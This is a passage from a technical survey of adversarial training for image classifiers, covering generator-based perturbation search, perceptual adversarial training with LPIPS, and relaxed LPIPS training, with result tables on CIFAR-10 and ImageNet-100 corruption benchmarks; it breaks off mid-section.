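If the generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, a training set that is 99.9% red leads to about 60 green or blue pictures in every 60,000 random draws. The classifier then learns too little about them, while the search finds them because they have a high loss. This supports Wong and Kolter's point that data augmentation works only if random draws are likely to produce the real changes. With balanced colours, the search gave slightly lower accuracy than random draws, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable training. For a deep network, the largest gap was much smaller, with 98.8% for AdvMix and 97.6% for random styles.

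They also trained classifiers to recognize four attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Accuracy at recognizing smiling in ordinary test photographs was 90.2% with ordinary training, 90.4% with random styles and 92.3% with AdvMix. Across the four attributes, AdvMix gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points over ordinary training, while random styles lowered accuracy on one attribute. L-infinity training lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases. The gains from AdvMix are small but consistent, and they don't depend on the strength of an attack, as robust accuracy does.

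### Searching for unfamiliar attributes

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, describe a picture by a list of attributes a, such as an object's size and material. A function F produces the altered picture x′ = F(x, a′) from new attributes a′. Their search minimizes

$$L_{cls}(x')-\beta\Big(\lambda_1\|h(x')-h(x)\|^2+\lambda_2\|a'-a\|^2\Big)$$

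where h(x) stands for the classifier's internal features and L_cls is low when the classifier still gives x′ the right label. The search therefore looks for pictures that are far from the original in features and attributes but that the classifier can still label. This is quite different from the inner maximization, although Gokhale and colleagues introduce the method as a min-max problem. It gives some protection against changed labels, but it also steers away from the pictures on which the classifier fails.

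In one test, the classifier had to identify the colour of a single object in pictures with combinations of attributes that were absent from the training pictures. The translation model was AttGAN, which edits chosen attributes and was also trained only on the training combinations. On new combinations of material and position, accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training, 65.5% with the better of two methods that alter pixels, and 69.5% with AttGAN. On new combinations of size and position, AttGAN's gain over that pixel method was only 0.7 points.

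F can also be a formula. Gokhale and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with adjustable Gaussian blur, noise or both, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

| Training | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 71.6% |
| Blur only | 78.4% | 75.1% | 49.3% | 75.4% |
| Noise only | 75.0% | 73.3% | 62.4% | 73.1% |
| Both | 77.8% | 74.1% | 65.8% | 71.6% |

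Training on blur improved accuracy on weather corruptions more than on blur. Unlike the gains from the snow and rain translators, this gain was on corruptions not included in training. But the comparison doesn't include training with random blur, so it doesn't show that the search helped.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps, have largely replaced older generators for making realistic images. A classifier could train on the diffusion model's edits that most increase its loss, as it does with MUNIT. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If the diffusion model takes 50 steps to make an image, ten rounds of gradient ascent require 500 forward and 500 backward passes for every training image, while MUNIT requires ten of each.

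Diffusion models can also improve adversarial training without defining the perturbation set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses their internal activations as an extra learning signal, alongside the established practice of training on images they generate. The perturbations are still small pixel changes, and the paper tests robustness to them with AutoAttack.

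*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) comes closer to a search over a diffusion model's output. It adds noise to a picture, removes the noise in a single step, and uses gradient ascent to find results that mislead the classifier. Using a single step avoids most of the computation. But the method is meant to improve randomized smoothing, and it searches for pictures that a person could not distinguish from the original, not for changes such as snow or fog. With a larger step size, the pictures became highly distorted and still fooled the classifier.

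A diffusion model used as an attack can change much more. *NatADiff* (2025) generates pictures from a text prompt while steering them towards a wrong class, for example from "tiger" towards "toilet paper". It computes the steering signal on randomly altered copies of the picture to get meaningful changes instead of faint pixel patterns. This introduced more features like those in natural misclassified photographs, along with slightly more visible artefacts. Training on such pictures would make labelling harder, because if the model draws a roll of toilet paper next to the tiger, "tiger" is no longer the only correct label.

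### When the generator fails

MUNIT can change labels because its discriminator rewards translated pictures that match the snowy collection as a whole, including how often each object appears. Suppose stop signs make up 10% of the clear pictures but 30% of the snowy ones. A translator that preserved every sign would produce too few stop signs, and the discriminator could use this to recognize its output. To match the snowy collection exactly, the translator would have to turn some other signs into stop signs, and the classifier would then train on those pictures with their original, now incorrect labels. The reconstruction terms discourage this, but none of them uses the label. Balancing the two collections would reduce the risk but would require labelling them.

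AdvMix assumes that fine styles do not affect the label. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2020), the supplement to the work of Gowal and colleagues, describes the altered faces as meaningful and plausible. But the alterations include make-up, which can change the correct label in lipstick detection, so a generator that gives a valid perturbation set for smile detection can give an invalid one for lipstick detection.

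A search can also make a generator's flaws worse, because it favours any change that raises the loss, and a smeared or half-erased sign does that as well as real snow. This may partly explain why extra gradient steps lowered accuracy on SVHN. Gokhale and colleagues saw a similar effect when they increased β, which rewards unfamiliar attributes. AttGAN, trained only on pictures of single objects, began to generate several objects of different colours in one picture, so the question "what colour is the object?" had no single answer. At a lower β it still generated extra objects, but in the same colour, so the label stayed correct.

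Robey and colleagues measured the effect of translator quality by saving copies of one MUNIT translator at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and training a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without a translator. Classifier accuracy rose as the translator improved.

Missing variety is harder to detect than bad pictures. AdvMix worked with a generator that rarely drew green and blue digits, but no search can find a style that the generator never draws. Wong and Kolter could measure such gaps by looking for the member of the set closest to each real altered picture. Without paired images, this comparison is impossible because nobody knows what a given street would look like in snow. Accuracy on real snowy photographs is still a useful test, but a low score could mean that the translator left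 out some kinds of snow or that the classifier failed to learn from the kinds it was trained on.

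## Training against a perceptual distance

A formula or a translator can produce only the kinds of change built into it. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid choosing a kind of change by using a perturbation set that contains every image within a given perceptual distance of the original, whatever mixture of warping, recolouring and noise produced it. They call training against this set perceptual adversarial training (PAT). The set is meant to contain changes that a person would barely notice. It is not meant to include thick fog or a 30-degree tilt, which leave the correct label unchanged but are easy to see.

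### A distance computed from activations

The distance, LPIPS, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through the same image classifier and compares the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes. At every position in the picture, a layer has a list of activations, one for each of its channels. LPIPS first rescales each list to have length 1. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the distance is then

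$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{i}\big\|\hat g_l(x)_i-\hat g_l(x')_i\big\|_2^2}$$

Here ĝₗ(x)ᵢ is the rescaled list at position i of layer l, and wₗ and hₗ are the layer's width and height. The formula averages the squared differences over positions in each layer and adds up these averages. It equals the straight-line distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ between two vectors that hold all the rescaled activations. The original LPIPS formula has no square root and multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights because LPIPS works well without them.

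For example, the list of activations (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The list (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so doubling every activation at a position doesn't change the distance. The list (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is at a squared distance of 0.08 from (0.6, 0.8).

With AlexNet as the distance network, the sum covers five layers. A distance of 0.5 means that the squared differences add up to 0.25, or 0.05 per layer if spread evenly. Two vectors of length 1 with a squared distance of 0.05 point in directions about 13 degrees apart. Because the formula averages over positions, a small part of the picture can change much more than this if the rest changes less.

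Zhang and colleagues tested the distance against people's judgements. They showed each person a small image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. People disagree, so even a human judge would match the others only 73.9% of the time. AlexNet activations without fitted weights scored 68.9% and the L2 distance 63.2%, where guessing would give 50%. LPIPS therefore closes about half the gap between L2 and a human judge. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of other networks, but none were optimized to fool a classifier.

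### The human study

Since an attacker might find changes that LPIPS rates as small but people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues ran their own study with adversarial images. They showed online workers an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then a second image, and asked whether the two were the same. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each. The table gives the share of pairs that workers called different:

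| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Flow | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual gradient ascent | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Workers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The JPEG attack changes the stored JPEG coefficients rather than the pixel values. The flow attack is Xiao and colleagues' warp with a limit on its size, and the recolouring attack is ReColorAdv. The last two rows show the attacks on the perceptual set, at LPIPS bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

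The average AlexNet distance for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs called different. ResNet-50 activations gave a slightly lower correlation. Even an untrained network gave a higher correlation than the L2 distance.

This is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of change on a roughly common scale. But the correlation is calculated from group averages, not individual images, and each attack appears at three strengths. Strengthening an attack increases the distance and makes the change easier to see, which helps any reasonable distance correlate highly with visibility.

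The agreement is weaker when only one strength is considered. At the medium bounds, which the main ImageNet tests use, workers noticed recolouring almost four times as often as L-infinity changes. The two perceptual attacks had the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, yet workers noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as the other. The Lagrangian attack may have used more of the allowed distance, or it may have found changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates.

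### Gradient ascent with a perceptual step

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks to search the perceptual set. The first, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), adapts the usual gradient ascent. In an Lp ball, the best small step is easy to compute from the gradient of the loss. In the perceptual set, the best step is the one that raises the loss most for a given change in activations. If J is the table of how fast each entry of φ changes with each pixel value, the attack looks for the step δ that solves

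$$\max_{\delta}\;\nabla L^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

where η is the step size in perceptual distance. The solution points in the direction

$$(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

This formula shrinks the step in directions that strongly affect the activations. Suppose an image has two pixel values that affect the loss equally and influence separate activations, but the first changes its activations twice as fast as the second. The best step then changes the second value four times as much as the first.

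For a 224 by 224 colour image, JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries, so PPGD never computes it in full. It approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the products of JᵀJ with a few vectors. These can be computed using the distance network.

If a step takes the image outside the set, PPGD has to project it back. It moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, far enough to reach the bound if the distance keeps falling at the same rate, and repeats this until the image is inside. Two or three repetitions are usually enough. A simpler method searches along the straight line between the altered image and the original. A PAT-trained network kept 28.7% accuracy against PPGD with the first method and 45.2% with the second, so the choice of projection affects the attack's strength, as it did for the Wasserstein ball.

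### The Lagrangian attack

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the projection after each step with a penalty of weight λ on any distance beyond the bound ε. Its loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. The weight λ starts at 0.01. If the search ends outside the bound, LPA multiplies λ by ten and searches again, for five rounds in all. It applies the projection only if the final image is still outside the bound.

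LPA steps along the gradient but sets the length of each step in perceptual distance. It makes a small trial move, measures how much the distance changes, and scales the real move accordingly. The step size starts at ε and shrinks to a tenth of that, so the search moves further early on and makes finer adjustments later.

LPA is usually much stronger than PPGD for a similar amount of computation. With 40 steps, and using an AlexNet separate from the classifier to measure distance, LPA takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes per image, while PPGD takes roughly 500 of each.

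An attack can also measure the distance with the activations of the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues call such an attack self-bounded, and one that uses a separate network externally bounded. The same PAT-trained ImageNet network had 39.6% accuracy under the strongest self-bounded attack and 2.4% under the strongest AlexNet-bounded one. The bounds were 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, because AlexNet gives distances about twice as large. Self-bounded attacks are probably weaker because they must change the predicted label while barely changing the activations used to compute it. The set of images they allow also differs between classifiers, so Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for all their main tests.

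### The training procedure

PAT uses Fast-LPA, a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, as its inner maximization. Fast-LPA runs the search once, with ten steps, and raises λ from 1 to 10. It leaves out the final projection, so some training images lie outside the bound.

When the classifier being trained is also used to compute the perceptual distance, ten attack steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for ordinary gradient ascent on pixels. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

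Laidlaw and colleagues tried two forms of perceptual adversarial training (PAT). PAT-self measures distance with the network being trained, so the set of allowed perturbations changes as the network learns. PAT-AlexNet uses a separate AlexNet with fixed weights. Both attack only the images that the network already classifies correctly. When PAT-self attacked every image instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

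### Transfer to other attacks

The main test uses attacks that PAT did not train on, and reports union accuracy, the share of test images that withstand every attack in the list. The classifiers are all ResNet-50s. The results on ImageNet-100, at the medium bounds from the human study, were:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Flow | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
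| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Flow | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
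| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT-self's union accuracy is more than two and a half times that of L2 training, the best of the alternatives. The gain comes from the flow and recolouring attacks, where PAT-AlexNet beats L2 training by 16 and ten points respectively. On unaltered images and under the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, the two are within a point of each other. In this experiment, training against the perceptual distance added robustness to warps and colour changes while keeping the robustness that L2 training provides.

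CIFAR-10 allows a comparison with more expensive ways of training on several attacks at once. The bounds were 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2, and there was no JPEG attack:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Flow | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Flow | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
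| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| One of the four at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1% | 36.8% | 43.4% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 21.2% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
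| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training on flow or recolouring alone gives almost no protection against the other. Training on the worst of all four attacks for each image reaches 21.4% union accuracy. PAT-self nearly matches this without training on any of the four attacks and in about a quarter of the time, although its clean accuracy is slightly lower. PAT-AlexNet reaches 27.8%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Manifold regularization, a method by Jin and Rinard that does not use adversarial training, has similar clean accuracy and a union accuracy of 21.2%.

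The accuracies in the rows for random choice look suspiciously low. A network trained on the flow attack in about a quarter of its steps should have more than 1.2% accuracy against it. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained on a random choice between L-infinity and flow attacks had 58.4% accuracy against flow. Training on the worse of those two attacks gave 39.8% union accuracy over the same four types of attack, compared with 11.9% for L-infinity training alone. The attacks in that paper may be weaker, so its numbers are not directly comparable with PAT's, but they suggest that training on two well-chosen families can also greatly improve accuracy against others.

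According to Laidlaw and colleagues, PAT transfers because a moderate perceptual radius can cover all the attacks that look about equally strong to people. These attacks have much more similar LPIPS distances than L2 or L-infinity distances.

They also offer a diagram in which nearly all the images vulnerable to an L2 or flow attack are also vulnerable to the Lagrangian attack. This is weaker evidence, because the Lagrangian attack fools the networks on almost every image. Those images would include most of the ones vulnerable to nearly any other attack, whether or not the perceptual set contains the altered images that attack produces.

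### How much depends on the radius

PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to how far the training search may go:

| Training | Bound | Unaltered | Flow | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-self | 0.4 | 84.1% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| PAT-self, with projection | 0.5 | 83.9% | 17.9% | 5.8% |
| PAT-self | 0.5 | 82.4% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0% | 33.2% | 16.7% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

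Reducing PAT-self's bound from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers its union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%, about the same as L2 training. Most of the drop comes from the flow attack. Adding a projection at 0.5 has nearly the same effect, which suggests that much of PAT-self's success depends on training images outside its stated bound.

The right bound is also hard to choose without knowing the attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the average distance of the images that the four test attacks produced. It was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, and they cite this difference as the reason for giving PAT-self the smaller bound. PAT never trained on the attacks, but measurements of them influenced its settings, so the attacks were not completely unforeseen.

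The radius also explains a surprising result in the CIFAR-10 table. PAT-AlexNet is more robust to flow than the network trained on flow (64.5% accuracy versus 53.9%), and PAT-self is more robust to recolouring than the network trained on recolouring (71.0% versus 65.0%). Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT was simply training on larger changes. To check, they doubled the bounds of the single-attack training and left the tests unchanged. Accuracy rose to 76.1% against flow and 81.2% against recolouring, both well above PAT. The two networks' clean accuracy, 83.9% and 92.0% respectively, was also higher than PAT's.

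Someone who knows which of these attacks to expect should therefore train on it with a generous bound. However, the two networks trained with doubled bounds still had union accuracies of only 0.2% and 0.0%.

### Robustness inside the perceptual set

If PAT made a network robust to every image within the perceptual distance, the network would automatically be robust to any warp or recolouring inside it. The attacks on the perceptual set show that PAT does not achieve this. These are the accuracies at an AlexNet distance of 0.5:

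| Dataset | Training | PPGD | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | All four, highest loss | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Manifold regularization | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT-self | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT-AlexNet | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT-self | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT-AlexNet | 31.1% | 1.6% |

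Against the Lagrangian attack, the best networks keep only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-10 result is especially surprising because PAT-AlexNet was trained with a bound of 1.0, twice the bound in this test. The test bound is also less than half the average distance of the flow, colour and pixel attacks that the network resisted much better. The low accuracy is probably partly due to the weak search in training, which takes ten steps, while the Lagrangian attack takes 40 steps in each of five rounds.

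Even these figures may be too high. For manifold regularization, the usually weaker PPGD found more errors than the Lagrangian attack, so the Lagrangian attack does not always find the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested a PAT-AlexNet network that Laidlaw and colleagues had released for ImageNet-100, using an optimizer that handles the distance limit as an explicit constraint. At a bound of 0.5, it succeeded on every validation image, compared with 97.0% for the Lagrangian attack and 38.5% for PPGD. In the same tests, Fast-LPA exceeded its bound in 42% or 74% of cases, depending on the loss.

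The optimizer also searched for the nearest misclassified image to each of 85 pictures and always found one at a distance well below 0.5. This mainly shows that the network is not robust at 0.5. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* concludes that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable bound, but that depends on how the images look, and in the human study workers called only 27% of the Lagrangian attack's images different at that distance.

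Two other tests show weak worst-case robustness. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that PAT networks are highly vulnerable to attacks limited by a version of LPIPS trained to resist manipulation. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defences on a suite of 180 attacks. PAT ranked second by worst-case score, but on its worst attack it had only about 3% of the accuracy of a network trained on that attack.

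PAT's advantage against the flow and recolouring attacks is therefore an experimental result, and does not follow from robustness over a larger set that contains them. It could shrink against a new attack that finds the same weaknesses as the Lagrangian one. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) tries to improve transfer by adding a second search to PAT. This search looks for two images within the bound whose internal features are as far apart as possible, and training penalizes the distance between those features.

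### Common corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT on the fixed corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and on the corresponding 100 classes of ImageNet-C. They used the relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which measures how much a network's error rises above its error on clean pictures. For a corruption c with severities s from 1 to 5, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

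where E is the network's error. The scores below are averages over corruptions, and lower is better:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, all | CIFAR-10-C, weather | ImageNet-100-C, all | ImageNet-100-C, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| L-infinity | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| L2 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| PAT-self | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

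On CIFAR-10-C, PAT reduces the score from 1.59 to about 0.50, but L2 training already reduces it to 0.54. L2 training scores better against noise (0.16, compared with 0.22 for both forms of PAT), while PAT scores better against blur.

Because the measure subtracts clean error, a network can score better than another even if it makes more mistakes overall. If one network's error rises from 5% to 25% and another's rises from 28% to 38%, the second gets half the score of the first, where lower is better.

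The clean accuracies allow a rough correction. If corruption raises AlexNet's error by an average of D percentage points, another network's error on corrupted pictures is approximately its clean error plus its score times D. On CIFAR-10-C, this gives 17.6 + 0.50D for PAT-self and 15.0 + 0.54D for L2 training. PAT-self would make fewer mistakes than L2 training only if D were above about 65 points, which is implausible, so L2 training probably gives the lower total error. PAT-self has a lower error than the ordinary network once D is above about 11 points, so its improvement over ordinary training may well be real.

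On ImageNet-100-C, the same calculation gives 10.9 + 0.55D for the ordinary network, 27.4 + 0.37D for PAT-self and 24.3 + 0.39D for PAT-AlexNet. D would have to exceed 80 points for either form of PAT to beat the ordinary network. PAT therefore reduces the loss of accuracy under corruption, but the ordinary network almost certainly labels more corrupted images correctly.

For weather on ImageNet-100-C, PAT does worse than ordinary training even by the relative measure, at 0.60 and 0.61 compared with 0.56. Its error is higher on clean pictures and rises more in snow, frost, fog and changed brightness. L2 training is worse still, at 0.71. The perceptual set is designed for changes people barely see, and fog or snow thick enough to hide part of a scene is far outside it.

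## Cheaper perceptual training and the weaknesses of the distance

Laidlaw and colleagues chose their L2 radius of 1 for tests against attacks. A much smaller radius works better against ordinary blur, noise and weather. Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius for these common corruptions, and their result is the baseline that any wider perturbation set has to beat.

### L2 training with a small radius

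Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a one-step attack, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. They tried a range of radii and kept the one with the highest accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruptions and five severities. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10-C:

| L2 radius in training | All 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
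| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

At the best radius, 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. At a radius of 1, training no longer improved average accuracy on corrupted images. L-infinity training followed the same pattern, with accuracy on corrupted images falling from 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 to 73.8% at the usual 8/255. This helps explain why much of the earlier literature concluded that adversarial training does not help against corruptions, since those papers tested ready-made networks trained with radii meant for attacks.

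Choosing the radius on the test corruptions could make the result look better than it is. As a check, Kireev and colleagues chose the L2 radius again using four extra corruptions and got the same value. This is a mild check, because the extra corruptions closely resemble the other 15.

About two thirds of the gain from L2 training comes from the three noise corruptions, where it raises average accuracy from 52.9% to 81.6%. Over the other 12 corruptions, it raises average accuracy only from 80.1% to 83.8%.

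Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at the smallest radius. Both corruptions reduce contrast across the whole picture, which small pixel perturbations barely do. Every other method in the comparison also lost accuracy on these two corruptions. AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images with separate normalization layers and uses only the clean layers at test time, lost the least. Its accuracy was 88.2% on fog and 68.6% on contrast.

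On ImageNet-100-C, the best L2 radius raised accuracy from 47.5% to just 48.4%.

### Adding noise without a search

Adding Gaussian noise to half of each training batch is simpler and did better on both benchmarks, with 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 55.2% on ImageNet-100-C. On ImageNet-100, it also lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Adding noise to every image gave only 80.5% and 46.7%, because the networks then did worse at noise levels other than the one used in training.

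The comparison favours noise training because three of the 15 test corruptions are kinds of noise, and Kireev and colleagues present these results only for illustration. On the other 12 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, noise training averages 83.9% and L2 training 83.8%, so searching for the worst perturbation has no advantage over random noise there.

On ImageNet-100-C, noise training leads by 6.8 points. If the whole lead came from the three noise corruptions, accuracy on them would have to be 34 points higher on average. That is possible, but noise training may well help with some other corruptions too.

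### Perturbing the layers directly

Perceptual adversarial training is slow because it searches for images within a limit on LPIPS, and each step of the search needs extra passes through a network. Kireev and colleagues avoid this with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which changes the network's activations directly, without looking for an image that would produce them.

Suppose first that the distance uses a single layer. The network is then h(φ(x)), where φ computes the activations at that layer and h is the rest of the network. The perceptual search solves

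$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Let z stand for the change in activations. The same problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\,z}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+z),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z\|_2\le\epsilon,\quad z=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

The last condition requires some image x + δ to produce the new activations. It is also what makes the problem hard, and RLAT drops it:

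$$\max_{z}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+z),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z\|_2\le\epsilon$$

This leaves an ordinary L2 ball in the space of activations instead of pixels, and projecting onto it only means shortening z. But the search can now reach activations that no image produces. For example, two channels that always rise together on real pictures could move in opposite directions.

With several layers, the network is a chain of functions g₁ to g_L, and the search adds a separate perturbation to the input of each:

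$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_L}\; L\big(g_L(\dots g_2(g_1(x+z_1)+z_2)\dots+z_L),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z_l\|_2\le\epsilon_l$$

RLAT perturbs the input image, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the later blocks, and sets the perturbation z to zero everywhere else. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇ₗ at each perturbed point. RLAT then takes a single step of the full length εₗ, zₗ = εₗ∇ₗ/‖∇ₗ‖₂, and updates the weights with all these perturbations applied.

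In the derivation, each bound εₗ follows from the weight that LPIPS gives to the layer. In practice, Kireev and colleagues replace these bounds with a formula that worked well in trials:

$$\epsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\epsilon$$

Here dₗ is the number of activations at layer l and d_in is the number of pixel values, so larger and earlier layers get larger perturbations. The derivation also omits the step in which LPIPS rescales each list of activations to length 1. RLAT therefore searches a set that is only loosely related to the images within a given LPIPS distance, so its results are weak evidence about how useful that distance is.

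### Cost and accuracy

On CIFAR-10, training took 0.8 hours with the ordinary method, 1.3 hours with adversarial training in an L2 ball, 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with perceptual adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, L2 training took 5.8 hours and RLAT took 6.2. Perceptual training took 120 hours, but with a larger network and different hardware.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100-C |
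|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L2 ball | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| Perceptual | 93.4% | 82.4% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| Noise in half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

The 82.4% for perceptual training is its average accuracy over the five severities. Kireev and colleagues give 80.6% in their main comparison and don't explain the difference, but both figures are lower than the one for L2 training. Kireev and colleagues tuned the perceptual radius on CIFAR-10 and chose a far smaller value than Laidlaw and colleagues had used.

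On ImageNet-100, a ready-made ResNet-50 from Laidlaw and colleagues, trained to resist perceptual attacks, classified fewer corrupted pictures correctly overall than an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network. This agrees with the earlier estimate from the relative error scores. The ResNet-50 was more accurate only at the two highest severities, with 36.6% against 35.2% at severity 4 and 29.1% against 25.4% at severity 5, where it also beat RLAT (27.1%).

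RLAT beats L2 training by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C. Three RLAT runs with different random seeds averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the lead is probably real. Nearly all of it comes from noise, where RLAT averages 84.8% and L2 training 81.6%. On the other 12 corruptions, RLAT averages 84.0% and L2 training 83.8%. RLAT did slightly worse than L2 training on fog (76.7%) and contrast (62.6%), so perturbing the layers did not solve the problem with these two. The 0.4-point lead on ImageNet-100-C is too small to mean much.

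RLAT also made the networks less overconfident. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6 percentage points to 9.9 with RLAT and 10.5 with L2 training. RLAT made almost no difference to accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which was 33.1% with RLAT and 33.2% with ordinary training.

### Combining it with data augmentation

RLAT is more useful as an addition to data augmentation, because the gains partly add up:

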